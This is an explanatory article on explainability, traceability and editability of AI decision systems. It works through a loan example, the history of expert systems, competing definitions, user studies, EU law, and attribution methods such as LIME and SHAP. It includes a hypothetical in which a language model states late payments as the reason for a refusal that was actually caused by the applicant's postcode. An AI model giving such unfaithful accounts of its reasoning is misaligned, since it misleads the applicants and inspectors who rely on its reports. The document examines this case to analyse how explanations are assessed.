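# Explainability, traceability and editability in AI decision-making: definitions and measurement

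## Background: one loan decision made by three kinds of AI system

Explainability, traceability and editability are properties of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make decisions. A system is explainable to the extent that a given audience can understand the reasons for its behaviour. Its decisions are traceable to the extent that someone can reconstruct where they came from and how they came about. The system is editable to the extent that a person can change an identified part of the decision process and get the intended change in the results and no other. A decision here is whatever the system produces to do its task on a given input, whether a class, a score, a text or an action.

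A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A bank can keep perfect records of a calculation that nobody understands, and a clerk can understand a rule but be unable to rewrite it without causing errors in cases it had decided correctly. The properties matter most when a decision affects people who had no say in choosing the system. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites wrongful denials of parole and a pollution model that rated the air as good during the 2018 California wildfires, while people were finding ash on their cars.

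### Models, networks and agents

A model is a procedure, usually a mathematical one, that turns an input into an output. Most models contain parameters, which are numbers that determine how much each part of the input affects the output. People can set these by hand. In machine learning, an algorithm sets them through training, which means running the model on many past examples, comparing the outputs with the right answers and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error.

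A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed mathematical function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the parameters, and a large network has billions of them. A language model is a neural network trained largely to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It produces whole answers by repeating that prediction. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. An agent is a system in which a model, now usually a language model, also takes actions such as searching a database or sending a message, receives the results as new input and continues from them.

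### The applicant and the three systems

Suppose a person with a stable income, a blemished credit history and high debt applies to three lenders, each using a different kind of system.

The first lender uses system A, a scorecard. It computes

z = -1 + 1.5·(stable income) + 1.0·(clean credit history) - 2.0·(high debt)

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the applicant and 0 if it does not. The formula 1/(1+e^-z) then converts z into a number between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as the probability that the applicant will repay. System A approves the loan when that probability is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when z is at least 0. For this applicant z = -1 + 1.5 + 0 - 2.0 = -1.5. The probability is 0.18, and system A refuses the loan. (Rudin reserves the term "scoring system" for models with whole-number points. Doubling everything in system A gives such a model, with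 3, 2 and -4 points and a pass mark of 2, and it makes the same decisions.)

System B is a neural network that the second lender trained on its past loans. It takes in several hundred numbers about the applicant and returns a probability of repayment, which is again too low for approval. Because nobody can read the reasons off the network's weights, the lender has attached an explanation tool, a separate program that analyses the network and charts the inputs that seem to have counted most. For this applicant, high debt is at the top of the chart.

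The third lender uses system C, a language model that receives the application and the lending policy as text. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning that mentions the steady salary, the late payments and the size of the debts, and then a verdict of "refuse". If the lender also lets the model query a credit register or request payslips before the verdict, system C is an agent.

### Closed models and opaque models

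People often call systems like these black boxes. Rudin points out that the term can mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that somebody owns and keeps secret. The first kind is opaque, meaning that people cannot understand it even with full access, and the second is closed, meaning that outsiders can obtain only its outputs, however simple its workings.

COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of a new arrest, seems to be closed but not opaque. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could follow the formula if the company published it. The score draws on more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. Because the formula is secret, defendants cannot tell whether a mistake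 changed their score.

Publishing a closed model makes it open, but publishing an opaque one doesn't make it easier to understand, although outsiders can then see which variables it uses and experiment on it. If the first lender keeps its formula secret, its model is closed, even though a schoolchild could check the formula if it were published. If the second lender publishes every weight of its network, system B is open but still as opaque as before. System C may well be both closed and opaque, since many companies sell access to a language model without releasing its parameters. Rudin adds that secrecy can lead to complexity, because outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a short formula, which gives a company that wants to protect its formula a reason to make it longer.

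### Why, from what, and can it be changed?

The applicant, or an inspector acting for them, may want to know why the lender refused the loan, what the refusal came from, and whether anyone can change the reasoning behind it.

System A's formula gives a complete answer to the first question. High debt subtracted 2.0 from z, stable income added only 1.5, and the starting value was -1. The formula also shows that without the high debt, z would be 0.5 and the probability 0.62, enough for approval. A clean credit history alone would have raised the probability only to 0.38. No applicant with high debt can get a loan from this lender, because the highest z such an applicant can reach is -0.5.

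The formula shows which three facts entered the sum, but not which register supplied the debt figure, who decided how much debt is "high", or which past loans determined the weights. Tracing these origins requires records kept by the lender.

System A is easy to change, and the lender can check the side effects beforehand because three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of applicant. If the lender changes the debt weight from -2.0 to -0.5, this applicant just passes, and the only others who newly pass are people with high debt who have both a stable income and a clean history. If the lender instead raises the starting value from -1 to 0.5, the same two kinds of applicant pass, but so do people with low debt who have neither a stable income nor a clean history. Both edits correct this decision, but the second also leads to loans that the lender may never have meant to make.

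System B's explanation comes from the attached tool, which is a separate program from the network that refused the loan. The tool's chart may be right, or it may resemble the case Rudin describes, in which an explanation reproduces a model's outputs almost perfectly but relies on features the model never used. The calculation is easier to trace than to explain. Engineers can store the input, the version of the network and every intermediate number, then replay the whole computation, but this shows millions of multiplications without giving a reason for the refusal. Editing the chart doesn't change the network's decisions, and no single weight in the network represents debt. To change how the network treats debt, engineers can retrain it on different data or alter some of its weights, but they then have to test how this affected decisions about other applicants.

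System C gives the applicant a written explanation in ordinary language, at whatever length the lender chooses. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether it describes the process that led to the verdict, because the model might have produced the same refusal after different reasoning text, or after none. The lender can preserve the visible steps of the decision by logging the application, the policy, the reasoning text and any replies from the credit register. The lender can also rewrite the policy, or delete the sentence about late payments and have the model continue from the altered text. If the verdict stays the same after the deletion, that sentence may have played no part in it.

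### How rule-based systems answered, and what learning changed

In the 1970s, users could ask MYCIN such questions and get answers drawn from the same rules that had produced its advice. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules stated by human specialists. It advised physicians on the likely causes of an infection and on antibiotics. One of its rules was that a round, gram-negative bacterium is probably Neisseria, with a certainty of 0.8.

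*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays the rule it is trying to apply: the stain, shape and oxygen needs of the organism are already established, so if the infection did not start in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves one level up, to the goal of identifying the organism, for which the program needs the category. The command HOW moves down instead, to how MYCIN established a fact. For the oxygen needs, it cites Rule 027, and for the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

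These answers, like the trace of MYCIN's reasoning, came from a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. MYCIN built the tree during the consultation, with one node for each goal, and used it to store the rules it had tried, whether each had succeeded, and why any had failed.

The project's members also wanted experts to be able to act on what they read. In their retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, they write that they were strongly influenced by a 1973 essay in which Gorry argued that a program must identify the steps and facts in a deduction so that an expert can correct them. TEIRESIAS, which Davis (1979) describes in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, put this into practice by letting a physician repair MYCIN's rules without a programmer.

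In Davis's example, MYCIN has wrongly listed the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa and left out two others. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to Pseudomonas. The expert accepts the rule but says it should not have applied, because it requires the organism's category to be unknown and MYCIN should have deduced the category. TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have deduced it and marks the clause where each failed. The expert accepts both, concludes that a rule is missing and types one in. TEIRESIAS turns it into code, translates the code back into English for approval, and stores the rule with its author, the date and the reason for adding it. It then reruns the case, and all three errors are gone. This was an easy test, because Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule. The rerun also covered only one patient, so it could not show whether the new rule would make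 MYCIN's advice worse for others.

MYCIN's explanations could show a rule but not the medical mechanism that made it true, because the system did not contain that information. This was a serious gap when students used it to learn. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, adds that the code for drawing up lists of drugs was separate from the rules, so the explanations did not cover it, and that HOW was of little use for the harder faults, which arose from unexpected interactions among many rules.

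Still, the rules that the physician read and the expert rewrote were the same rules that the program ran. This is no longer true of models that learn from data. A neural network runs on its weights, which in Preece's words are "unlikely to be informative to anyone". Preece's example of the difficulty is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, did very well at first and then failed. Users did not know why it had failed and had no way of getting an explanation from the system. Researchers responded with methods that analyse a trained model and construct an explanation afterwards, like the tool attached to system B.

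No standard appears to define explainability, traceability and editability together. The nearest official grouping comes from the European Union. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) include transparency among seven requirements. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues* restates that requirement and divides it into traceability, explainability and communication (telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do). None of the three covers editing. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* comes a little closer to including it, because it recommends giving people enough information to challenge a decision that harms them, but a successful challenge can overturn one refusal without changing the system.

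*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, and proposes verification, traceability and correction. Verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every possible input. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the causal chain behind a decision. Correction means reliably changing a system's behaviour without retraining it in full. It is broader than editability because Guo and colleagues also count safeguards that override an unsafe action at the last moment. An override changes the outcome but leaves the reasoning that led to the unsafe action in place.

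## What "explainable" and "interpretable" mean

System A's formula, system B's chart and system C's paragraph each count as an explanation of the refused loan under some definitions but not others. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of "explanation", "explainability", "interpretability" or "transparency". Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined.

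### The competing definitions

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a system to people, or present it to them, in terms they understand. Technical specification TS 6254, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025), defines explainability in much the same way, as the property of an AI system that enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. The specification notes that some people call this property interpretability, and it does not distinguish between the two terms.

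Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object to using "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. They define interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one that covers anything a model does to clarify its workings. On this view, system A is interpretable even if it never explains anything, and system C explains itself without being interpretable. The distinction is hard to maintain, and the paper's own glossary later defines interpretability as an ability to explain.

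The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes the terms in yet another way. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. The 2.0 that system A subtracts for high debt would fall under explainability, and what a probability of 0.18 means for a loan application under interpretability.

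Whether a lender has kept a promise to use "explainable" AI could depend on the definition. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the first lender could keep it by publishing system A's formula to people who can read it, because the specification also counts ways of helping people reach their own interpretation. Under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, the system has to produce details or reasons.

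"Transparency" also has several meanings, so substituting it does not avoid the problem. Lipton uses it to mean understanding the mechanism by which a model works. ISO/IEC uses it to mean communicating appropriate information about a system, such as its limitations and data sources, to the people concerned. Mittelstadt reserves it for questions about how people designed, tested and governed the system. If the second lender published thorough documents on system B's training data and test results, system B would be transparent by the ISO/IEC and Mittelstadt definitions, but Lipton would still call the network opaque.

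Most of these definitions refer to a human being, and two explicitly mention an audience. ISO/IEC calls explainability a property of the system, but the words "a given human audience" make it depend on the audience as well, since the same system can be explainable to its engineers but not to its customers. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin their definition with "Given an audience" for this reason. ISO/IEC's definition of an inherently interpretable model requires the model's own structure to hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible way, but does not specify an audience. The specification adds that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify.

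The audience matters because people want explanations for different purposes. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that nobody needs an explanation where mistakes have no serious consequences or where long use has shown that a system works. Sorting mail by postal code is one of their examples. The need arises when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. A lender may want fair decisions, for instance, but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance, so someone has to look at the reasons and recognise the unfair ones. An engineer doing this needs to know how the system works internally. ISO/IEC suggests that a refused applicant is better served by facts they can understand and control. For such a person, an explanation can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually drove the decision.

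### Three ways of understanding a model

Lipton divides transparency into three narrower properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output, using the model's parameters, in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs much as system A does, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution even on unseen data, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

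*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses all three terms but describes algorithmic transparency differently from Lipton, as full openness of the mathematical process from input to output. A neural network with published weights would seem to meet that description, although it does not meet Lipton's.

Decomposability can also mislead readers, because a weight that seems to describe one feature depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

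### One decision or the whole model

An explanation is local if it describes how a model reached a single decision, and global if it describes how the model reaches decisions in general. "High debt ruled you out" is a local explanation, and system A's formula is a global one. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a rejected applicant needs a local explanation and that someone looking for bias needs a global one. A lender could give a thousand rejected applicants true local explanations, and none of them could tell from their own explanation that the lender rejects people from one district far more often than people from others.

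Mittelstadt requires less of local explanations, which can be adequate if they identify one critically influential feature, even if they leave out the remaining steps. Global understanding can also be partial. A person may understand the whole model at once, which is feasible only for small models, or just one component, such as a single weight or branching point.

A decision tree with a million leaves can pass the local test and fail the global one. A decision tree is a model made of questions, in which each answer determines the next question until a leaf gives the verdict. If the tree is balanced and every question has two answers, each applicant's verdict takes only about 20 questions. A person can follow those 20 steps and see why an applicant failed, but can't contemplate all 999,999 questions in the tree. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two forms, one depending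 on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one output, and concludes that being a decision tree does not by itself make a model interpretable. A very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The local explanation is also incomplete, because the 20 steps show why the applicant was refused but often not what would have led to approval. A different answer to the first question would lead to the other half of the tree, which has half a million leaves, and the 20 steps contain no information about that half. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* avoids both problems by limiting the depth of its ordinary decision trees. A tree limited to five questions per applicant has at most 32 leaves, which a person can read through.

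Now suppose the first lender keeps system A but replaces the names of the three facts with codes:

z = -1 + 1.5·x1 + 1.0·x2 - 2.0·x3

The arithmetic is as easy as before, so the model is still fully simulatable, both for one applicant and as a whole. It is no longer decomposable, because Lipton's definition excludes models with anonymous features. An applicant who learns that x3 lowered their score by 2.0 points can't tell that the reason was debt. The lender's staff understand the refusal because they have the key to the codes. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the scorecard is therefore explainable to the staff but not to the applicant.

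### Reasons that caused a decision and reasons that would have been enough

A harder case is when the stated reason would justify refusing the loan but played no part in the refusal. Suppose the third lender's policy rules out anyone with more than three late payments in a year, and the applicant has had five. System C writes that it refuses the application because of the late payments, but the applicant's postcode caused the language model to refuse it. The model would have refused the same person even with no late payments.

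ISO/IEC has separate terms for the two reasons. A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system based its decision. A rationale for a single decision identifies causes that affected that decision. A justification is information sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not it affected the decision. In this example, the postcode is the rationale and the late payments are a justification. For system A, high debt is both, because it lowered the score and is enough on its own for a refusal.

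ISO/IEC's definition of explainability does not distinguish between a rationale and a justification. The specification defines an explanation as either one, expressed in a form people can understand, and the "reasons" in its definition of explainability can also be either. System C can therefore count as explainable even though people who read its text won't learn about the postcode.

So wide a definition has some merit. Lipton points out that people's explanations of their own decisions can be useful even though they are unlikely to reveal how their brains reached them. Citing the late payments shows the applicant that the lender's policy permitted the refusal, and lets them dispute the record if the credit register has confused them with somebody else. But even if they won that dispute, the model would still refuse them because of the postcode. ISO/IEC itself lists "ensuring that a decision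 was taken for the right reasons" among the purposes of explainability, and a justification cannot serve that purpose.

Other definitions give different results. Mittelstadt considers a model fully interpretable only if a human can understand the full set of causes of an output, so system C does not qualify. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are less clear. Their glossary associates an explanation with an accurate proxy of the decision maker, but their final definition requires only details or reasons that make the system's functioning clear or easy to understand, and does not repeat the accuracy requirement.

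ISO/IEC provides a partial check called behavioural accuracy, which measures how well the decisions someone would expect from an explanation match the decisions the system makes. An inspector who believed system C's text would expect it to approve otherwise sound applicants with a clean payment record. If it refused such applicants from certain postcodes, the inspector could see the mismatch. The refusal of a single applicant with both late payments and one of those postcodes could not reveal it, because both factors point to refusal.

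### How researchers measure understanding

A definition that refers to human comprehension requires a way to measure it. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how closely the test resembles real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. For an explanation meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers measure whether doctors make better diagnoses with it, and compare the result with how much explanations written by people help. This is expensive, but success is strong evidence because the evaluation tests what the system was built to do.

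Human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one that laypeople can do. In forward simulation, a participant receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not it is correct. For system A, the researcher would show the formula and a new applicant and ask what the verdict will be. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and says what must change in the input for the model to give a different one. For the refused applicant, the right answer is to remove the high debt. Researchers can also ask which of two explanations is better, but this measures preference, and people may prefer the explanation that sounds right.

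In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a formal property of a model, such as its number of features or the depth of a decision tree, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property makes models easier to understand.

Participants can score well on a simulation test without understanding the decisions they predict. If a lender refuses nine applicants in ten, a participant who always answers "refuse" will be right 90% of the time, so researchers need to compare the score with that of people who received no explanation. With the coded scorecard, a participant who can add would predict every decision correctly and still have no idea what the lender cares about.

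*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of whether simulatable models help people. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

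In the first experiment, 1,250 participants each guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price (forward simulation), saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed its predictions. On ordinary apartments, the participants who saw the two-feature model's weights would on average have done better by adopting its figure.

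People who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure among the weights corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

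Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, and their later experiments support that explanation. When participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, those with visible weights got better at correcting it. When the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than those who saw none. The experiments show that a person can predict a model well and still fail to notice when it is wrong, but the participants were laypeople and the models were simple sums, so the size of these effects may not carry over to loan officers or to neural networks.

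Explanations in ordinary language raise a similar problem. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge the output of a language model that checked factual claims. Each participant saw eight claims, with the model's verdict of true or false, its degree of certainty, and two documents they could open on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also received explanations of the verdict, and another received explanations of the model's uncertainty. Instead of an explanation, the control group received a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

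Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they relied on the model or how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, however, the group with explanations of the verdict rated them 5.1 for usefulness, while the control group rated its bare restatement 4.7. Explanations also reduced the share of people who opened every document, from 83% in the control group to 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations.

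Warren and colleagues suggest that the documents may have made up for the missing explanations, since everyone could read them. The study also measured reliance and perceived usefulness. It did not ask participants to predict what the model would do with another claim, so it cannot show how well they understood the model.

The explanations of the verdict show how easily a justification can pass for a rationale. Warren and colleagues told the model to explain its verdict with reference to the documents, and made sure that each explanation began by naming the parts of the evidence "with the most impact" on the verdict. That phrase describes a rationale, but a model told to explain a verdict can produce a sound argument for it without establishing that those passages had any impact.

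### What the law counts as an explanation

European law has moved closer to requiring the rationale for a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Where the regulation allows such decisions under a contract or with the person's consent, Article 22 entitles the person to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision, since the word "explanation" appears only in that recital.

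The EU Court of Justice answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. The Viennese court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false, and asked the Court of Justice whether she had a right to enough detail to check it. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

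The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result. The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and it must be concise and intelligible enough for them to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The court accepted that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is the question participants answer in counterfactual simulation. A company that objects that the information contains a trade secret must give it to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

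The words "actually applied" make the court's standard stricter than ISO/IEC's. System C's remark about late payments would not meet it, even if true. The standard also depends on the audience, so the first lender should tell the applicant that high debt alone ruled them out instead of sending the equation.

The second lender's tools are probably not enough for it to comply. A complete replay of system B's computation would be accurate, but the court considers that kind of step-by-step description insufficient. The chart is short and readable, but the lender would have to show that it matches what the network actually did.

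The GDPR's protection is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms. But an explanation of the system's role may not include the reasons for its output. If a loan officer refused the applicant after reading system B's score, the lender might argue that it need only describe how much weight the officer gave the score.

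The date from which Article 86 applies is uncertain. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. Article 86 is among the Act's provisions on remedies, not its requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But a lender could argue that the right applies only to high-risk systems, and that its credit model will not legally be one until the postponed rules take effect.

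## Explanations produced after the decision

The chart that the second lender attached to system B is a post-hoc explanation, because a tool produced it by analysing the network after training. Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged. Most of them produce either a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output, or a changed version of the input that would have led to a different decision. Each attribution method defines "contributed" differently.

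### LIME: a simple substitute for one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME works on any model, open or closed, as long as the user can submit inputs and receive outputs.

To explain system B's refusal, LIME would create a few thousand imaginary applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's data, and run the network on each of them. It would then fit a linear model, in effect a small scorecard, to the network's outputs. The weights of this substitute are the explanation. LIME chooses them to minimise

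Σ π(z)·(f(z) - g(z))²

where f(z) is the network's output for an imaginary applicant z, g(z) is the substitute's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like the real applicant. A cap on the number of features keeps the result readable.

The result shows which features push the output up or down for applicants much like this one. The user decides how alike they must be by setting how fast π(z) shrinks. LIME returns the weights 1.5, 1.0 and -2.0 when applied to the z of system A with all three features allowed, because the model is already linear.

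Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the applicant, no linear substitute will match it, although LIME can measure the mismatch on its own samples and report it. The features LIME uses may also be unsuited to explaining the model. LIME explains an image by greying out patches and recording how the output changes, but no set of patches can explain a model that calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone.

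### Shapley values and SHAP

In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called the method SHAP. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

SHAP starts with nothing known about the applicant, reveals the features one by one, and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. The credit may depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. The attribution of feature i is

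φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the output to expect from someone about whom only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only this formula has all three of the following properties. The attributions plus the average output equal the actual output. A missing feature gets an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

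For system A, suppose each of the three facts is true of half of applicants and the facts are independent. The average z is then -1 + 0.75 + 0.5 - 1.0 = -0.75.

| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Average | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| Clean credit history | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| High debt | -2.0 | 1 | 0.5 | -1.0 |

Learning the applicant's income raises the expected z from -0.75 to 0, learning their credit history lowers it to -0.5, and learning their debt lowers it to -1.5, which is their actual score. The three contributions are the same in any order, because each is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Credit history counts against this applicant even though its weight is positive, because they lack something that half of the others have.

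SHAP values depend on the other applicants used for comparison. If nine in ten applicants had high debt, debt would contribute only -2.0 × 0.1 = -0.2, and a chart would show credit history as the main reason for the refusal, even though the scorecard and the applicant were the same. Removing the debt would still be enough for approval, while a clean credit history would not. SHAP values measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between this applicant's score and the average, so the feature with the largest value may not be the one the applicant should change.

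### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly. Engineers can compute it for a neural network with little computation if they have access to the weights. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains why the gradient is a poor measure of how much a feature contributed to the output. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as income goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. For someone with an income of 2, the gradient is 0, so income seems irrelevant, although with no income the output would have been 0 instead of 1.

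Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves from there to the actual input in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x - x'))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the model, x the actual input, x' the baseline and α the fraction of the path covered. In the income example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives income an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness, so they show how the features together produced that difference. Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

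Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even when both are computed exactly. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two limits, and an applicant has an income limit of 1 and a collateral limit of 3. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients credits the entire offer to the income limit because it is the smaller. Shapley values credit each limit with half because the offer would be zero if either limit were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective".

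A proof that an attribution method is the only one satisfying certain axioms gives users a reason to choose it only if they care about those axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of axioms that uniquely identify it within a class of methods.

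### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant learns that the bank refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. The explanation can help the person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without requiring the company to disclose how the model works.

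For system A, the counterfactual follows from the formula. Removing the high debt raises the probability to 0.62, while a clean history alone gives only 0.38, so removing the debt is the smallest change that leads to approval.

When a model has several hundred inputs, it is no longer obvious which change is smallest. Somebody has to decide whether £5,000 less debt is a smaller change than two more years in the same job. Some changes are also useless as advice because the applicant cannot make them, such as becoming younger. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one. Each counterfactual still assumes that everything else stays the same, which may be false if the applicant pays off the debt from savings that the model also counts.

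### Why the answers are exact for the scorecard

System A's z is a plain sum, so high debt lowers it by 2.0 whatever else is true of the applicant. The order in which SHAP reveals the facts therefore makes no difference, and three numbers describe the model's behaviour completely once the weights and averages are known. Anyone can also check the counterfactual against all eight kinds of applicant.

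In system B, the effect of debt may depend on income, age and hundreds of other numbers. An attribution summarises these effects in one figure, and different networks can have the same figure. Computing it exactly is usually impossible, since 300 features form more sets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Tools such as Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee obtained by giving LIME's regression a particular set of weights, estimate the values from a sample. A network usually cannot run with inputs missing, so the tool fills the gaps with values from other applicants. If it treats the features as independent, it may run the network on data for a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

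Counterfactual searches for complex models usually rely on rules of thumb too. The hypothetical applicant they find would get a different decision, but the search may have missed one closer to the real applicant.

### Methods that disagree about the same decision

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) investigates how often these differences matter. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

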